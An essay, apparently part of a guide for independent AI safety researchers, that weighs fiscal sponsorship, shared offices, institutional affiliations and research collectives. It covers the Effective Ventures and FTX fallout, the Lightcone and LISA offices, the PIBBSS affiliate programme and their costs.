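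One reader, an independent alignment researcher, asked what obligations an "employee" would have. Bos replied that sponsorship shouldn't restrict the independence of the research. She told another reader that "hiring" just meant the money would go through an organization with tax benefits before it reached the researcher. This is reasonable as a promise not to interfere, but under US law the arrangement she describes comes close to a conduit. An American sponsor must keep the right to intervene in the research, even if it chooses not to.

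The proposal would have given one body both the legal power of an employer and a coach who regularly saw how the work was going. That might have allowed the body to notice a stalled project and act on it, but it might also have made researchers more careful about what they told their coach. Catalyze planned a pilot for July 2023 but later changed its approach. In Manifund's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, it argued that the field had too few open research positions and proposed to help found new organizations that could create them. When Catalyze Impact (2025) advertised for new staff, incubating such organizations was its main work.

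Nobody seems to have published data on whether sponsored researchers do better work than similar people without a sponsor. Sponsors mostly offer counts and testimonials. Rethink Priorities reports that it has added 114 people to its projects' staff and obtained 32 visas. The director of Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, credits Rethink Priorities with saving hundreds of hours of operations work. Apollo Research's chief operating officer says the team launched far more quickly than it could have alone. On Ashgro's home page, *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, two clients praise its help with bureaucracy, budgets and payments.

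Sponsors probably save their clients time, although the clients who report this are satisfied ones. Whether the saved time leads to better research is much less certain. Apollo and Epoch have both grown into independent organizations, but Rethink Priorities received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects, so it could have picked teams that would have succeeded under any competent sponsor.

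### Effective Ventures

Sponsorship also exposes a project to whatever happens to its sponsor. Effective Ventures began in 2011 as an umbrella for two projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. It became two charities, one in Britain and one in the United States. By November 2022 they sponsored 11 projects and three independent researchers. The projects included the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, the Centre for the Governance of AI, BlueDot Impact and EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund.

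The projects had a combined budget of more than $100 million, but the organization supporting them was still set up for a much smaller operation. Neither charity had a chief executive, so part-time boards made the executive decisions. The only in-house lawyer, who had started in July 2022, covered the projects that operated in Britain, and the American charity had no full-time equivalent. Board members worked more hours than is usual at a nonprofit, but they oversaw so many projects that each got too little of their time. The charities also had no policy for dealing with a project that endangered the others.

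In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Effective Ventures had received millions of dollars from FTX and its foundation, and two of its trustees also held positions at the foundation. Some projects had already spent money that the foundation had promised but not paid, so in effect they had used general funds that nobody had assigned to them. FTX's bankruptcy estate could also try to recover past donations.

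The projects were not separate legal entities, so a claim over a donation to one of them was a claim against the charity that housed them all. Lawyers advised the charities to say as little as possible. In November and December 2022, staff on every project needed central approval for any public statement about FTX, and the charities did not relax this rule significantly until February 2023. *EA orgs' legal structure inhibits risk taking and information sharing on the margin* gives another example. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, had to stop its pledge drive after FTX collapsed. Its director said the board had made a cautious general rule and had no time to consider exceptions.

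The law firm Mintz reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. That investigation and related work cost over $750,000 in legal fees. Britain's charity regulator also opened an inquiry, which found that the trustees had acted diligently and complied with their legal duties, according to *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK*.

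The two charities announced in December 2023, in Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, that they had settled with the FTX estate for $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. They paid with money that had originally come from FTX or whose donors had agreed to that use, so the projects didn't have to fund the settlement from other people's gifts. The projects suffered more from a year of legal work, restrictions and uncertainty than from the payment.

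Effective Ventures announced at the same time that every project would leave. Most of the projects wanted to, and the boards had come to see the shared structure as a danger in itself. A charity that holds a lot of money is an attractive target for lawsuits, and each additional project adds another possible reason to sue. The projects also had different attitudes to risk. Some needed to speak publicly and often, and a mistake by one of them would also have harmed the projects that gained nothing from publicity.

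Leaving took longer than the one to two years that the charities expected. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) records that the Centre for the Governance of AI left in November 2024 and 80,000 Hours in March 2025. Leaving was also expensive, and Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism Spinout Costs* (2024) describes a $460,000 grant to the British charity towards the cost of one project's departure and another to the American charity for the same purpose.

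By early 2026 that project, which had merged with EA Funds, was the only one left. In *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism said that it aimed to leave by mid-2026. The British charity will not take on new projects, and its trustees expect to wind it down in 2026 or later.

A solo researcher is unlikely to ruin a sponsor but could easily be harmed by another project's mistakes. Under Model A, the researcher's salary, research budget and freedom to speak in public all depend on an organization that is also liable for its other projects. Model C keeps the researcher's own liabilities separate, but a claim against the sponsor could still put at risk any money it hasn't yet paid out. *The Models*, a summary from Colvin and Petit's book, also describes Model L, in which the sponsor sets up a limited liability company for each project.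 This protects the sponsor, and so indirectly its other projects, from claims over what one project does. A separate company is easier to justify for a team of ten than for one person on a one-year grant.

Takagi advises founders to look at a sponsor's financial health, key staff and grasp of its legal duties before comparing fees. After Effective Ventures, it also seems sensible to ask which other projects the sponsor hosts, how many lawyers and accountants it has, and what happens to a project's money if another project gets into trouble.

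Zachary Robinson, who became chief executive of the American charity two months after FTX collapsed, still thinks fiscal sponsorship can be done well. He has said there is demand for it, but a new sponsor would be better than a reformed Effective Ventures. He thinks a sponsor should decide how much risk it will accept and tell projects before they join. It should also hire experienced legal and financial staff before a crisis, when they cost less and have time to prepare. One reader of the 2023 announcement added that sponsorship belongs in an organization that exists mainly to provide it, with a board chosen for time and practical skill rather than prominence in the movement.

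## Shared offices and coworking spaces

The host of a shared office provides members with desks, meeting rooms and often meals, and decides who gets in, what they pay and how long they can stay. It doesn't choose their research questions or supervise their work, and usually nobody in the office controls their money. People there may still hear about a member's research every day, whereas a fiscal sponsor, which does control a researcher's money, seldom looks closely at the research.

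A host can have complete control over who uses its office. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a charity that runs a shared office in London, can withdraw any membership "in its complete discretion", according to LISA's *Membership overview*. A researcher who loses a desk keeps their grant, research question and results. But a host can consider someone's research when deciding whether to renew their place, so its control over admission can mildly influence the work.

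### How an office could improve research

Much of the help that researchers give one another takes only a few minutes. When Fox, Brozowski and colleagues announced LISA, they gave the examples of helping someone install a software package and spending ten minutes attacking someone's new interpretability idea. An ordinary coworking space is a poor place for this because few people there know the subject, and researchers may not want strangers to overhear sensitive conversations.

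An office can also help people find collaborators by letting them get to know each other before they commit to a project. Working among others gives the day a routine, and *My trial period* describes how this helped after a hard month at home. Talks bring in people from outside. LISA has hosted a talk on automating research into AI control (ways to keep AI systems safe even if their aims are bad) and hackathons with BlueDot.

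But nobody in the office is obliged to give a researcher this help. Suppose the researcher whose proof keeps failing joins an office with 99 other people, three of whom know enough mathematics to judge it. If she has lunch with five people chosen at random, the chance that at least one of those three is at the table is about 15%. The chance is almost the same in an office five times as large, with 15 such people. The larger office helps her more only if she looks for the right people or somebody introduces her to them.

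Another researcher in a shared office may sit down with her, but he has his own deadlines and doesn't have to read her draft or ask about it again. The office staff look after the building and the food, so she has many chances to get feedback but no manager. People who already ask for criticism will probably get more of it in a shared office, but someone who is ashamed of being stuck can still hide it.

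### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley, California, in August 2021. The offices were for people trying to reduce the risk of human extinction and, more broadly, people in effective altruism and the rationality community, which grew up around LessWrong and focuses on clear thinking. On 26 January 2023, the organizers told members that the offices would close on 24 March. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace later published their internal messages in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023).

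An estimated 500 to 600 people had used the offices, including guests and people who came to parties. About 100 had more or less permanent access. FAR.AI and two other organizations had their main office there, and many MATS fellows came for two and a half months at a time.

According to Pace, three considerations largely decided who could come. The team favoured people whose work it respected. It also invited people and organizations in good standing in the movement, for example because they had a major funder or their research was widely read. It kept out people who had broken important norms, or whom it expected many others to find repellent or frightening. In the last year, Pace had chosen people mainly on good standing, and he increasingly doubted that this selected those who had done great work.

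Some of the organizers' complaints were about the office itself. Pace had hoped that members would help each other grow into world-class researchers, but he thought they invested little in one another. Few new projects came from collaborations in the office, except between people who already had a long history together. He mentioned a few exceptions, including a series of maths talks and some sessions run by John Wentworth.

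This is the most direct evidence on whether a shared office creates collaborations, and it is discouraging. It is one organizer's impression, without a count, but he had built the place and had good reason to notice its successes. He may have missed other benefits. Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three resident organizations and 13 individual members, for about 45 minutes each on average, and learned of positive effects he hadn't known about, but he didn't list them. For instance, having colleagues nearby might have helped someone through a bad month without leading to a new project.

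Pace also found that running an office gave him little room to improve anything. He might want to help people start projects or argue more rigorously, but he had in effect promised to provide a basic resource and stay out of the way. A host who leaves researchers free to run their own work gives up most of the tools a manager would use to help them. Pace also thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week at the office, and ideally half, to know how it was working, which was hard once the team had a second site.

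Habryka regretted how the office had affected people's standing. He had given in to strong social pressure to exclude interesting but slightly awkward people, which he thought was probably a terrible mistake. He also thought the arrival of Lightcone and Constellation, another Berkeley office, had made the local community's inner circles worse. Despite being well connected, he had become anxious about being left out himself. Exclusion probably hurts a solo researcher more than an employee, who has colleagues elsewhere.

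The organizers' larger reasons concerned the movement the offices served. Habryka had assumed that effective altruism and alignment research were roughly on track, so speeding them up would be good. He had doubted this for some time, and the collapse of FTX made him doubt it much more. He worried that alignment researchers had sped up AI development, and that their ideas had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Pace thought the movement was attracting more careerists. One member told him it was often impossible to tell whether a newcomer was interested in some research or trying to work out how to get rewarded.

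These doubts would apply equally to a grant programme or a conference, so the closure is weak evidence against shared offices. Habryka mainly feared that the offices had accelerated a harmful movement, which they could hardly have done unless they worked to some extent.

One of Habryka's worries about the movement also applies to offices. Many alignment researchers had told him that they found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social environment, and that distance from it had improved their ideas. He didn't know whether evidence would support this. If it did, a shared office might help people finish more work but make their ideas more alike. That would be a bad tradeoff for funders who support independent researchers to get a wider range of ideas.

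After closing its offices, Lightcone went on to run Lighthaven, a venue in a converted Berkeley hotel. When a reader later asked how that fitted with closing the offices, one of the team replied that Lighthaven mostly hosts programmes and events, with only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff. He also said that charging for most things had made the social dynamics "a lot less weird and sycophantic".

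A researcher who gets a free desk and free meals has more to lose by annoying the host than one who pays, although the one who pays may have to use grant money.

Members had eight weeks to find somewhere else to work. Pace thought this was enough time for the resident organizations to make new plans and for MATS mentorships to continue undisturbed. He offered to help anyone who had difficulty. The members, like the projects at Effective Ventures, lost their arrangement for reasons that had little to do with their own work.

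### LISA

LISA opened in September 2023. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, who direct MATS, were among its founders. Its early members included Apollo Research, BlueDot, researchers employed elsewhere, and several funded independent researchers.

Fox and colleagues argued that people working alone are less productive, though they gave no data. They also pointed out that many strong people finish MATS or a relevant PhD and then can't find a job in AI safety because there are too few. But they thought LISA should mostly support people who already had mentors or collaborators, or who had an exceptional record and would work well with new ones.

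In a funding request on Manifund, LISA promised researchers and small organizations "financial stability, collective recognition, and accountability". Stability would come from subsidized overheads, fiscal sponsorship, legal and immigration help, and a new annual fellowship. Recognition would come partly from scale, since a well-known centre can attract speakers and hold workshops that a lone researcher can't.

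The most ambitious part of LISA's plan was a fellowship to support ten researchers who had already shown evidence of important work, at about $100,000 each per year. Fellows would meet LISA's research director every two weeks for criticism and mentorship, and report on their progress every three months.

A fellow would have had someone responsible for following their work who knew the subject well enough to criticize it. The failed proof would have come up at the next meeting, and again two weeks later. LISA could presumably have refused to renew a fellowship that was going badly. If the director had let the fellows choose their research questions, the plan would have combined flexibility with management, feedback and accountability, a combination that a desk alone cannot provide.

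The fellowships may never have run. When LISA advertised for a chief executive in early 2025, it described coworking as its primary project. It listed six programmes that used the office, including the MATS extension and the research programme LASR Labs, but no fellowship of its own. Without the fellowships, the promise of accountability is much weaker. LISA also planned to evaluate residents' impact regularly, to check that it was still the best place to support their work, but for most residents the only support it could withdraw was a desk.

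LISA's funding request discussed three main risks:

- The people and organizations it supported might do worse than expected. LISA planned to back a wide range of research agendas, select members with expert help and review their impact, and it expected some ideas to fail.
- The best researchers might not come or might not stay. LISA met often with the heads of its member organizations to hear what they needed, and planned to move to a larger office.
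- The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, might make LISA redundant. LISA replied that the institute concentrated on evaluating the most capable models, while LISA would be a place for fundamental research.

The second risk LISA listed was that the best researchers might all get jobs in industry instead. LISA said that helping residents get such jobs was part of its mission, so the office was meant partly as a route into employment, and not only for researchers who wanted to stay independent for good. LISA's list of risks did not include Pace's main complaint about Lightcone, that members did little for one another.

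LISA's two directors and an advisory board of the heads of member organizations decided who could join. Residents mostly needed a record of good safety research or a convincing reference, as well as humility and curiosity. Such a board can judge research better than a landlord could, but an applicant with an unusual agenda has to convince people already committed to other agendas. LISA said it wanted to support many different agendas, which gives such applicants some protection.

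LISA's membership rules are less favorable to independent researchers now than they were at first. At its launch, LISA offered residents lunch, dinner and a desk they could use at any hour. Long-term residents paid varying rates, and LISA invited people who couldn't pay to get in touch anyway. Affiliate members could attend talks and workshops. An earlier version of LISA's membership page listed residents, affiliates, visitors and organizations, but the later version lists only visitors and organizations.

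Visiting members can use the communal areas and book coworking space, but one stated purpose of the category is to let people who mainly work elsewhere come in occasionally. Staff of member organizations can book fixed desks with resident privileges. People without an organization no longer have a category that clearly offers a permanent desk, although they may still get one through a programme.

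LISA became a registered charity in January 2025, according to Open Charities' *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. Its trustees include Kidd and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI. In early 2025 it had five full-time staff, and its individual researchers had ties to more than 50 other organizations and universities. In December 2026, La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* reported that LISA had signed up for six floors of a new building in London and planned to move in 2027. Its chief executive, Krzysztof Bar, said it had outgrown its current space.

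The new office will cover 82,000 square feet, almost as much as the 89,000 that OpenAI agreed to take nearby. Even at 150 square feet per person, it would hold more than 500 people, compared with the 120 in LISA's earlier budget. With that many people, members can't all get to know one another by chance, so introductions will matter more.

Growth shows that people want the desks, but it doesn't show whether the desks improve research. LISA's funding request included testimonials and a list of five papers written or co-written by people who worked mainly from its office. All five came out in September or early October 2023, within weeks of LISA's opening, so most of the work must have happened before then. Later papers would be somewhat better evidence, but LISA chose people with good records, who might have written equally good papers at home. This selection could also explain why Anthropic,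 Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute hired some of its residents.

The testimonials have a similar weakness, because people who found the office distracting were more likely to leave. LISA could learn more by holding a lottery for the last few desks among applicants it would be happy to admit, then comparing what the winners and losers had done a year later. Once it has moved, it may not turn away enough people to try this.

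### Constellation, FAR Labs and Mox

The San Francisco Bay Area has several other shared offices. Constellation, in Berkeley, hosts staff from several AI safety organizations and people on its own programmes, and it selects who works there. FAR.AI had to leave its main office when Lightcone closed, and in 2023 it opened FAR Labs, a coworking space in Berkeley for organizations and individuals working on AI safety. Mox opened in San Francisco in 2025 for a broader mix of people, including startup founders and AI safety researchers.

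A solo researcher choosing between a specialized office and a mixed one has to weigh expertise against variety. Most people in a specialized office can follow a conversation about alignment, and some may be looking for a collaborator or an employee. In a mixed office, fewer people can find the gap in a proof, but the researcher is less likely to absorb one community's view of which problems matter. Lightcone's organizers also came to value outside contact, and one of them described Lighthaven as much less insular than the old offices because its large events bring in people from neighbouring communities.

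Selective offices also give their members some reputation. A place at Constellation suggests that someone has reviewed the researcher's record and approved of it, though an employer learns less from this than from a reference by someone who has worked with the researcher. The reputation attached to a place also means that rejection does more harm to people who are good at research but bad at making an impression.

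### What a desk costs

Habryka and Pace put the running costs of the Lightcone Offices at about $70,000 a month for rent, $35,000 for food and drink, and $5,000 for contractors. Lightcone's staff time added roughly $75,000 a year. The total was about $1.4 million a year, or $14,000 for each of the 100 or so regular users. Rent made up about $8,400 of each user's share and food and drink $4,200.

The organizers thought the rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be. They had started in a WeWork, a commercial coworking space, so they could open within three weeks and find out whether people wanted an office. For about a year after that, they often wanted to be able to leave within two months. At a normal rent, the cost per regular user would have been about $11,000.

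The actual cost was higher for part of the time. In an online discussion, *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a reader put the yearly cost at $2.2 million, but that total counted a full year of staff time in every month. Lightcone replied that it had also rented a second floor for five or six months, which doubled the rent, and that food had cost more. It guessed the whole project had cost closer to $3 million. Spread over nearly 20 months, that is about $1.8 million a year, or $18,000 per regular user. Furniture added perhaps $136,000, though Lightcone expected to reuse about half of it.

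LISA's funding request set out three budgets for different levels of funding. The table compares the first two with Lightcone's costs. LISA budgeted for a full office, so the actual cost per person would be higher if some desks stayed empty.

| Office | Yearly cost | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, usual running costs | $1.4 million | About 100 regular users | $14,000 |
| Lightcone, average including the second floor | $1.8 million | About 100 regular users | $18,000 |
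| LISA, staff and minimal office functions | $1.22 million | Room for 120 | $10,000 |
| LISA, with subsidized space for individuals and new organizations | $2.28 million | Room for 120 | $19,000 |

The third budget, $3.74 million, added the fellowships and was $1.46 million higher than the second. Ten fellows at $100,000 each would account for only $1 million of that increase. Open Philanthropy recommended a $237,000 general support grant to LISA, less than a fifth of the smallest budget. LISA also had other funders and charged long-term residents.

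A desk at Lightcone's usual cost would take more than a fifth of an average BlueDot career grant of about $63,000, considerably more than a fiscal sponsor's fee would. Donors paid this cost for Lightcone's members. In 2022 the donors included the FTX Future Fund, which was backed by the exchange whose collapse helped to turn Habryka against the project.

Suppose it costs a funder $100,000 a year to support one researcher working from home, and a desk in a shared office adds $14,000. The desk has to make that researcher at least 14% more productive, or the funder would do better to support more researchers of the same quality. A smaller gain can justify the desk if good researchers are scarcer than money, or if the researcher would otherwise rent a desk somewhere else.

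A gain of 14% seems plausible for someone who loses whole weeks to isolation or indecision, but much less plausible for someone who already has a quiet room and several colleagues reading their drafts. Researchers have measured the effects of proximity in other workplaces, but nobody seems to have done so in an alignment office.

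## Affiliation with an existing organization

An affiliate has a recognized tie to an organization but is not on its regular staff. Organizations often make this distinction on their websites. For example, Topos Institute's *Team* page lists research affiliates separately from staff.

Affiliation differs from employment because the host normally has no right to direct the affiliate's work, even if it pays for it. It also differs from paying for a desk, because the host chooses affiliates for their research and lets them use its name. Constellation has offered both desk rental and affiliation. According to its *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight*, it charged fees for general hosting and ran a free programme for visiting researchers.

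The word "affiliate" covers three quite different arrangements.

| | Title only | Access | Stipend and regular support |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher gets | A listing and the use of the host's name | Seminars, unpublished work, an office, computing power or help with a visa | Money and a contact person, often with access as well |
| Who chooses the question | The researcher | The researcher, usually within the host's field | The researcher, but the host decides which agendas to pay for |
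| Who reads the work | Possibly nobody | Colleagues who take an interest | The contact person and whoever decides on an extension |
| Who can end it | The host, with little effect on the research | The host, which may also end the researcher's right to stay in the country | The host, which also stops the money |

Owain Evans runs Truthful AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, and is also an affiliate of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. He already has funding and colleagues, so the affiliation probably adds little for him, but it could matter much more to someone who has neither.

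Constellation's visitor programme is a good example of access. According to *Visiting Fellowship*, fellows spend three to six months at its Berkeley office, with a limit of six months in any two years. Constellation covers travel, housing and weekday meals but doesn't pay a stipend. It expects fellows to come in at least three days a week on average, and has no compulsory activities. In an earlier call for applicants, Constellation described the programme as neither a mentorship nor a job. It wanted people who already had funding, and who either had a mentor or could mostly direct themselves. LISA's former affiliate membership was a lighter form of access.

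### University visiting posts and visas

Universities are among the few hosts that can offer a researcher funded by someone else a legal way to live in the country. One Canadian alignment researcher with independent funding wanted to move to the United States or Britain for several years, but found that the special visas open to Canadians required a job, except for a two-year British one. Someone suggested that the researcher ask a university.

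In the United States, the usual route is the J-1 visa for exchange visitors. According to Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory that the University of California manages, J-1 scholars can pay their own way or have an outside body pay. A research scholar can stay for between three weeks and five years, but any unused time is lost. The scholar must also be there in person, and since 2024 Berkeley Lab has required its J-1 visitors to be on site three days out of five.

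The department is likely to allow a shorter stay than the visa does. One department at UC Berkeley generally takes visiting scholars for six months to a year and approves them one year at a time. It may allow up to two years if there is a compelling need. That would not have given the Canadian researcher a long-term affiliation.

The researcher also has to find a professor willing to host them, and the professor has reasons to refuse. The department's policy, which exists to control the work of processing invitations and visas, places financial obligations on both the visitor and the professor. The direct cost can be small. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Visa Information*, the department or professor pays $670 for a J-1 application and $515 for an extension.

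Visitors may have to sign away some rights even if the university doesn't pay them. According to Stanford University's *Visiting Scholars*, every visiting scholar must sign a patent and copyright agreement. Stanford has a different version for unpaid visitors who already have such obligations to another employer. A researcher on a fiscal sponsor's payroll might need that version, because the sponsor may already own what they produce.

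### A university title, outside money and no supervisor

If the researcher whose proof keeps failing became a visiting scholar at Berkeley for a year, funded by her own grant, she could put the university's name on her papers. She could also attend CHAI's weekly research seminars, which are open to anyone currently at the university, according to CHAI's *Work With Us* page. If she presented the proof at one, somebody might find the mistake in an afternoon.

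But she can also sit at the back all year and present nothing. UC Berkeley's *The 5-Step Guide for Hosting Visiting Scholars & Visiting Student Researchers* counts failing to monitor a visitor as a mistake, so her host has some duty to monitor her. A busy professor could probably fulfil it by checking that she comes in and follows the rules, without reading any of her mathematics. Her funder and her host might each assume that the other is supervising her.

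She has gained reputation and access, but nobody manages her work. The host can decline to renew her post and the funder her grant, but neither is likely to know in month four that she is stuck. She could easily improve this arrangement by asking the professor, before accepting the post, for an hour a month to go through her work. If the professor refuses, she at least knows that the post doesn't include regular supervision.

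### What access is worth

The main argument for affiliation is that much of what a researcher needs to know isn't public. In early 2026 someone with a policy background described trying to work independently on AI governance and biosecurity. They contacted researchers with related projects, found a promising question on a list, defined its scope and began to map the relevant regulations. They then learned that someone at an established organization was already working on nearly the same topic. The independent researcher blamed this on lacking the contacts and access to unpublished research that come with a salaried post.

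This story supports the access argument less than it seems to. The newcomer had been talking to several experts throughout, and none of them knew about the other project either, so affiliation with one of their organizations might have made no difference. If 20 organizations were equally likely to be running the competing project, knowing everything about one of them would reveal it only one time in 20.

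A place where people from many organizations meet should do better. Constellation's office hosts more than 100 people a week from dozens of organizations. Constellation's *Programs* quotes Erik Jenner, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, as saying that he learned about many ideas there that later became highly influential. The newcomer proposed a simpler remedy, in which anyone who takes a question from a public list adds a dated comment saying so. That would prevent some duplication without anyone having to join anything, but only if people kept their comments up to date.

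Access to insiders matters more when they don't write for outsiders. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish at machine-learning conferences. Transformer reports that a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Contacts also make recruitment easier. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. An affiliate who spends six months near such people becomes someone they know, but this puts good researchers elsewhere at a greater disadvantage.

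### Borrowed reputation

Readers who see a university's name under a paper may assume that somebody there has checked it, but if the affiliation is only a title, perhaps nobody has. If the paper turns out to be badly wrong, the name has misled readers, and the university can end the affiliation without having to explain how the mistake got through. An employer finds it harder to distance itself from research it paid for and managed.

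The title may not help the researcher much either. If nobody at the host supervised an affiliate, nobody there can give a reference based on working with them. A person who reviews applications told the newcomer in governance that high-quality single-author work was an especially strong signal. Someone who can produce such work may benefit more from an affiliation's seminars than from its name.

A funder or employer can find out whether an affiliate title means much by asking who at the host organization has read the researcher's last two drafts.

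### The Principles of Intelligence affiliate programme

Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) is a nonprofit that brings ideas and researchers from fields such as neuroscience, ecology and physics into AI safety. In late 2023, under its earlier name, PIBBSS, it launched an affiliate programme that gave people with their own research agendas support well beyond a title or a desk.

At the launch, PIBBSS offered a full-time salary of $5,000 a month for six months, with a possible extension to 12. Each affiliate would typically have a call every two weeks with a "point person" for advice on research and strategy. PIBBSS also offered quarterly research retreats, introductions, money for conferences and computing, and office space for those who wanted it. It said it would adapt all this to whatever helped each person most. Affiliates could live anywhere, work part-time or keep an existing research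 post.

In return, affiliates had to attend the retreats and write a quarterly report on their progress and plans. PIBBSS called the reports an "accountability structure", but they had consequences because the review at six months decided whether the salary continued. On the usual schedule, an affiliate would have had about 13 calls and written two reports in the first six months. This arrangement combined management, feedback and accountability, as LISA's planned fellowship would have done.

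The terms later became more generous. PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* gives a stipend of $6,000 to $10,000 a month, and more for exceptional candidates, and adds engineering support. Applicants no longer need previous experience in AI safety, only deep expertise in a relevant field and an understanding of the problem it could solve. PrincInt still aims to provide a long-term home, including permanent positions, which would bring the most successful affiliates close to ordinary employment.

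Affiliates direct their own work, but the host influences which questions get studied by choosing whom to pay. In 2024 PIBBSS hired three researchers for the summer to help set the programme's technical directions and priorities and start looking for candidates. Ryan Kidd of MATS, who gave PIBBSS $25,000 through Manifund, worried that it was moving away from unusual ideas towards mainstream interpretability. He thought this might attract more funding but would be a mistake, because the field needed a home for "weird ideas". An affiliate whose agenda no longer matched the host's priorities could keep working on it, but might not get an extension.

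Kidd also thought the programme could develop researchers whom MATS was badly suited to train: those who connect new theory with experiments and sometimes start a new line of work. At the time, MATS lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, and chose people to fit its mentors' preferences rather than for their own ideas. Kidd put the ideal time for developing such researchers at 12 to 24 months, so an affiliation of the full 12 months would only just reach that range.

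This support is expensive for the number of people it reaches. In an early appeal, PIBBSS put the cost of another affiliate at $35,000 for six months, including the standard salary of $30,000. In a later funding request on Manifund, it put the figure at about $50,000. PIBBSS had six affiliates at the time, and said that as of January 2025 it would use extra donations to add fellows to its three-month summer fellowship before adding affiliates.

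Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* records three grants for the fellowship, totalling $1,686,290, that Open Philanthropy recommended in April 2025. By March 2026 PrincInt had stopped actively enrolling affiliates, although it still accepted general applications in case the programme expanded. Its openings for early 2026 included the summer fellowship and two-year postdoctoral posts at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, paying C$70,000 to C$90,000 a year. The postdoctoral posts last longer than an affiliation but suit fewer agendas, because they are for research on the mathematical foundations of interpretability.

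At least one existing affiliation continued after the pause began. In spring 2026 Brill, a former astrophysicist who works on AI safety, still described himself as a PrincInt research affiliate.

### Institutes that pay for a researcher's own agenda

Constellation used to offer experienced people a year-long salaried residency to do self-directed work in one of its focus areas. By November 2026 it no longer listed the residency among its programmes, though it says it may arrange a paid residency for a visiting fellow who lacks funding.

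The Astera Institute, a science nonprofit in Emeryville, California, still pays people to follow their own ideas, much as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does in biomedicine. Its *First Residency Cohort* (2024) offered about 20 people a year's salary of $125,000 to $250,000 to work on "an important problem of their choosing". Residents could also propose a team budget, use substantial computing power and ask for longer-term support. Astera also provides benefits and generally expects residents to publish everything openly. Its *Residency Program* for 2026 began in August and required residents to work on site throughout.

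The residency is for open science in general, so an alignment researcher competes with people from many other fields. It is also close to employment. The application form for the 2025 cohort offered to sponsor qualified applicants for an H-1B, a work visa that requires an employer, and said the usual annual quota would not apply. A resident may therefore get a salary and visa from an employer and still choose what to work on, at least for a year.

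### What became of affiliates

There is little evidence on outcomes for affiliates. PrincInt reports 73 alumni in government, AI safety labs and universities on its home page, *Connecting scientists with an AI safety use-inspiration*. But in mid-2026 PIBBSS gave almost the same number for its fellowship alone, so one can probably learn little about affiliates from the figure. The organization's retrospective on 2024 also covers the fellowship.

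In one of Constellation's testimonials, Alex Mallen said that without the visiting fellowship he probably wouldn't have got his job at Redwood Research, a research nonprofit, at least not within the following year. If he is right, access changed his career, but it did so by leading him into employment.

The best case for the PIBBSS programme is Adam Shai, a neuroscientist with a doctorate from Caltech and over ten years of research experience. He and his colleagues found evidence that a language model's internal activity represents its beliefs about the process that generates its data. Shai later cofounded Simplex, a research organization that studies how AI systems represent the world. Mahalingam (2025) reports in *Understanding intelligence* that Simplex had a grant from Astera by August 2025. Shai now also mentors at MATS. Publishing results and founding a research group were among the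 successes PIBBSS had hoped for at the programme's launch.

Other results are more modest. Two researchers in the first group of affiliates began and finished a study of lying in language models, and a workshop at a major machine-learning conference accepted it. Another affiliate, Fernando Rosas, had written more than 125 journal articles on complex systems. He said that a PIBBSS retreat had shown him a way into AI safety, where he had previously seen only engineers building bigger models and vague talk about policy. His account suggests that a retreat can help researchers enter the field even without a stipend.

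Selection could explain much of PIBBSS's record, because it chose affiliates mainly for proven, excellent research, through word of mouth and very limited public rounds. Someone with Shai's experience might have done equally well on a plain grant. PIBBSS does credit its research director, a former research engineer, with significantly improving the quality and speed of Shai's experiments. This specific claim is more informative than the later success of Simplex, because an experienced neuroscientist could easily lack that engineering skill, and money alone might not have supplied it quickly.

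## Research collectives

Unlike fiscal sponsorships, shared offices and affiliations, a research collective has no host that can end the arrangement. Its members choose what to work on together, any of them can leave, and none of them employs another. In *Collaborations in ML*, Liu (2022) made a similar distinction when she told newcomers to machine learning that working with one's manager, mentor or students doesn't count as collaboration.

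A small nonprofit is a legal entity with a payroll and a director. It differs from a collective mainly because of the payroll, since an employer can tell staff to work on something else. A group can register as a charity to receive donations and still be a collective, as long as nobody depends on it for a salary. Members of a fellowship cohort are also peers, but a programme chose them and decides when they finish. The same is largely true of the teams at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme.

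A researcher who joins a collective gives up some flexibility. Members have to agree on a question before they can work on it together, and someone who keeps wanting to work on a different one will end up working alone again.

### How peers hold one another to account

Aether is a small group that studies the safety of AI agents built on language models. Its three members began full-time work in May 2025, and Aether's *How we spent our first two weeks* describes in unusual detail the habits they agreed on. Each would post daily goals and progress in a channel the others could read, and write a longer update before a weekly check-in. They set aside an hour a week for their most important uncertainties. They also wrote down goals for the first six months, such as one or two papers at a major conference, and forecast how well they would do.

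By August they were following only some of these practices. They didn't think this had delayed their work, but it shows how easily rules lapse when nobody has the authority to enforce them.

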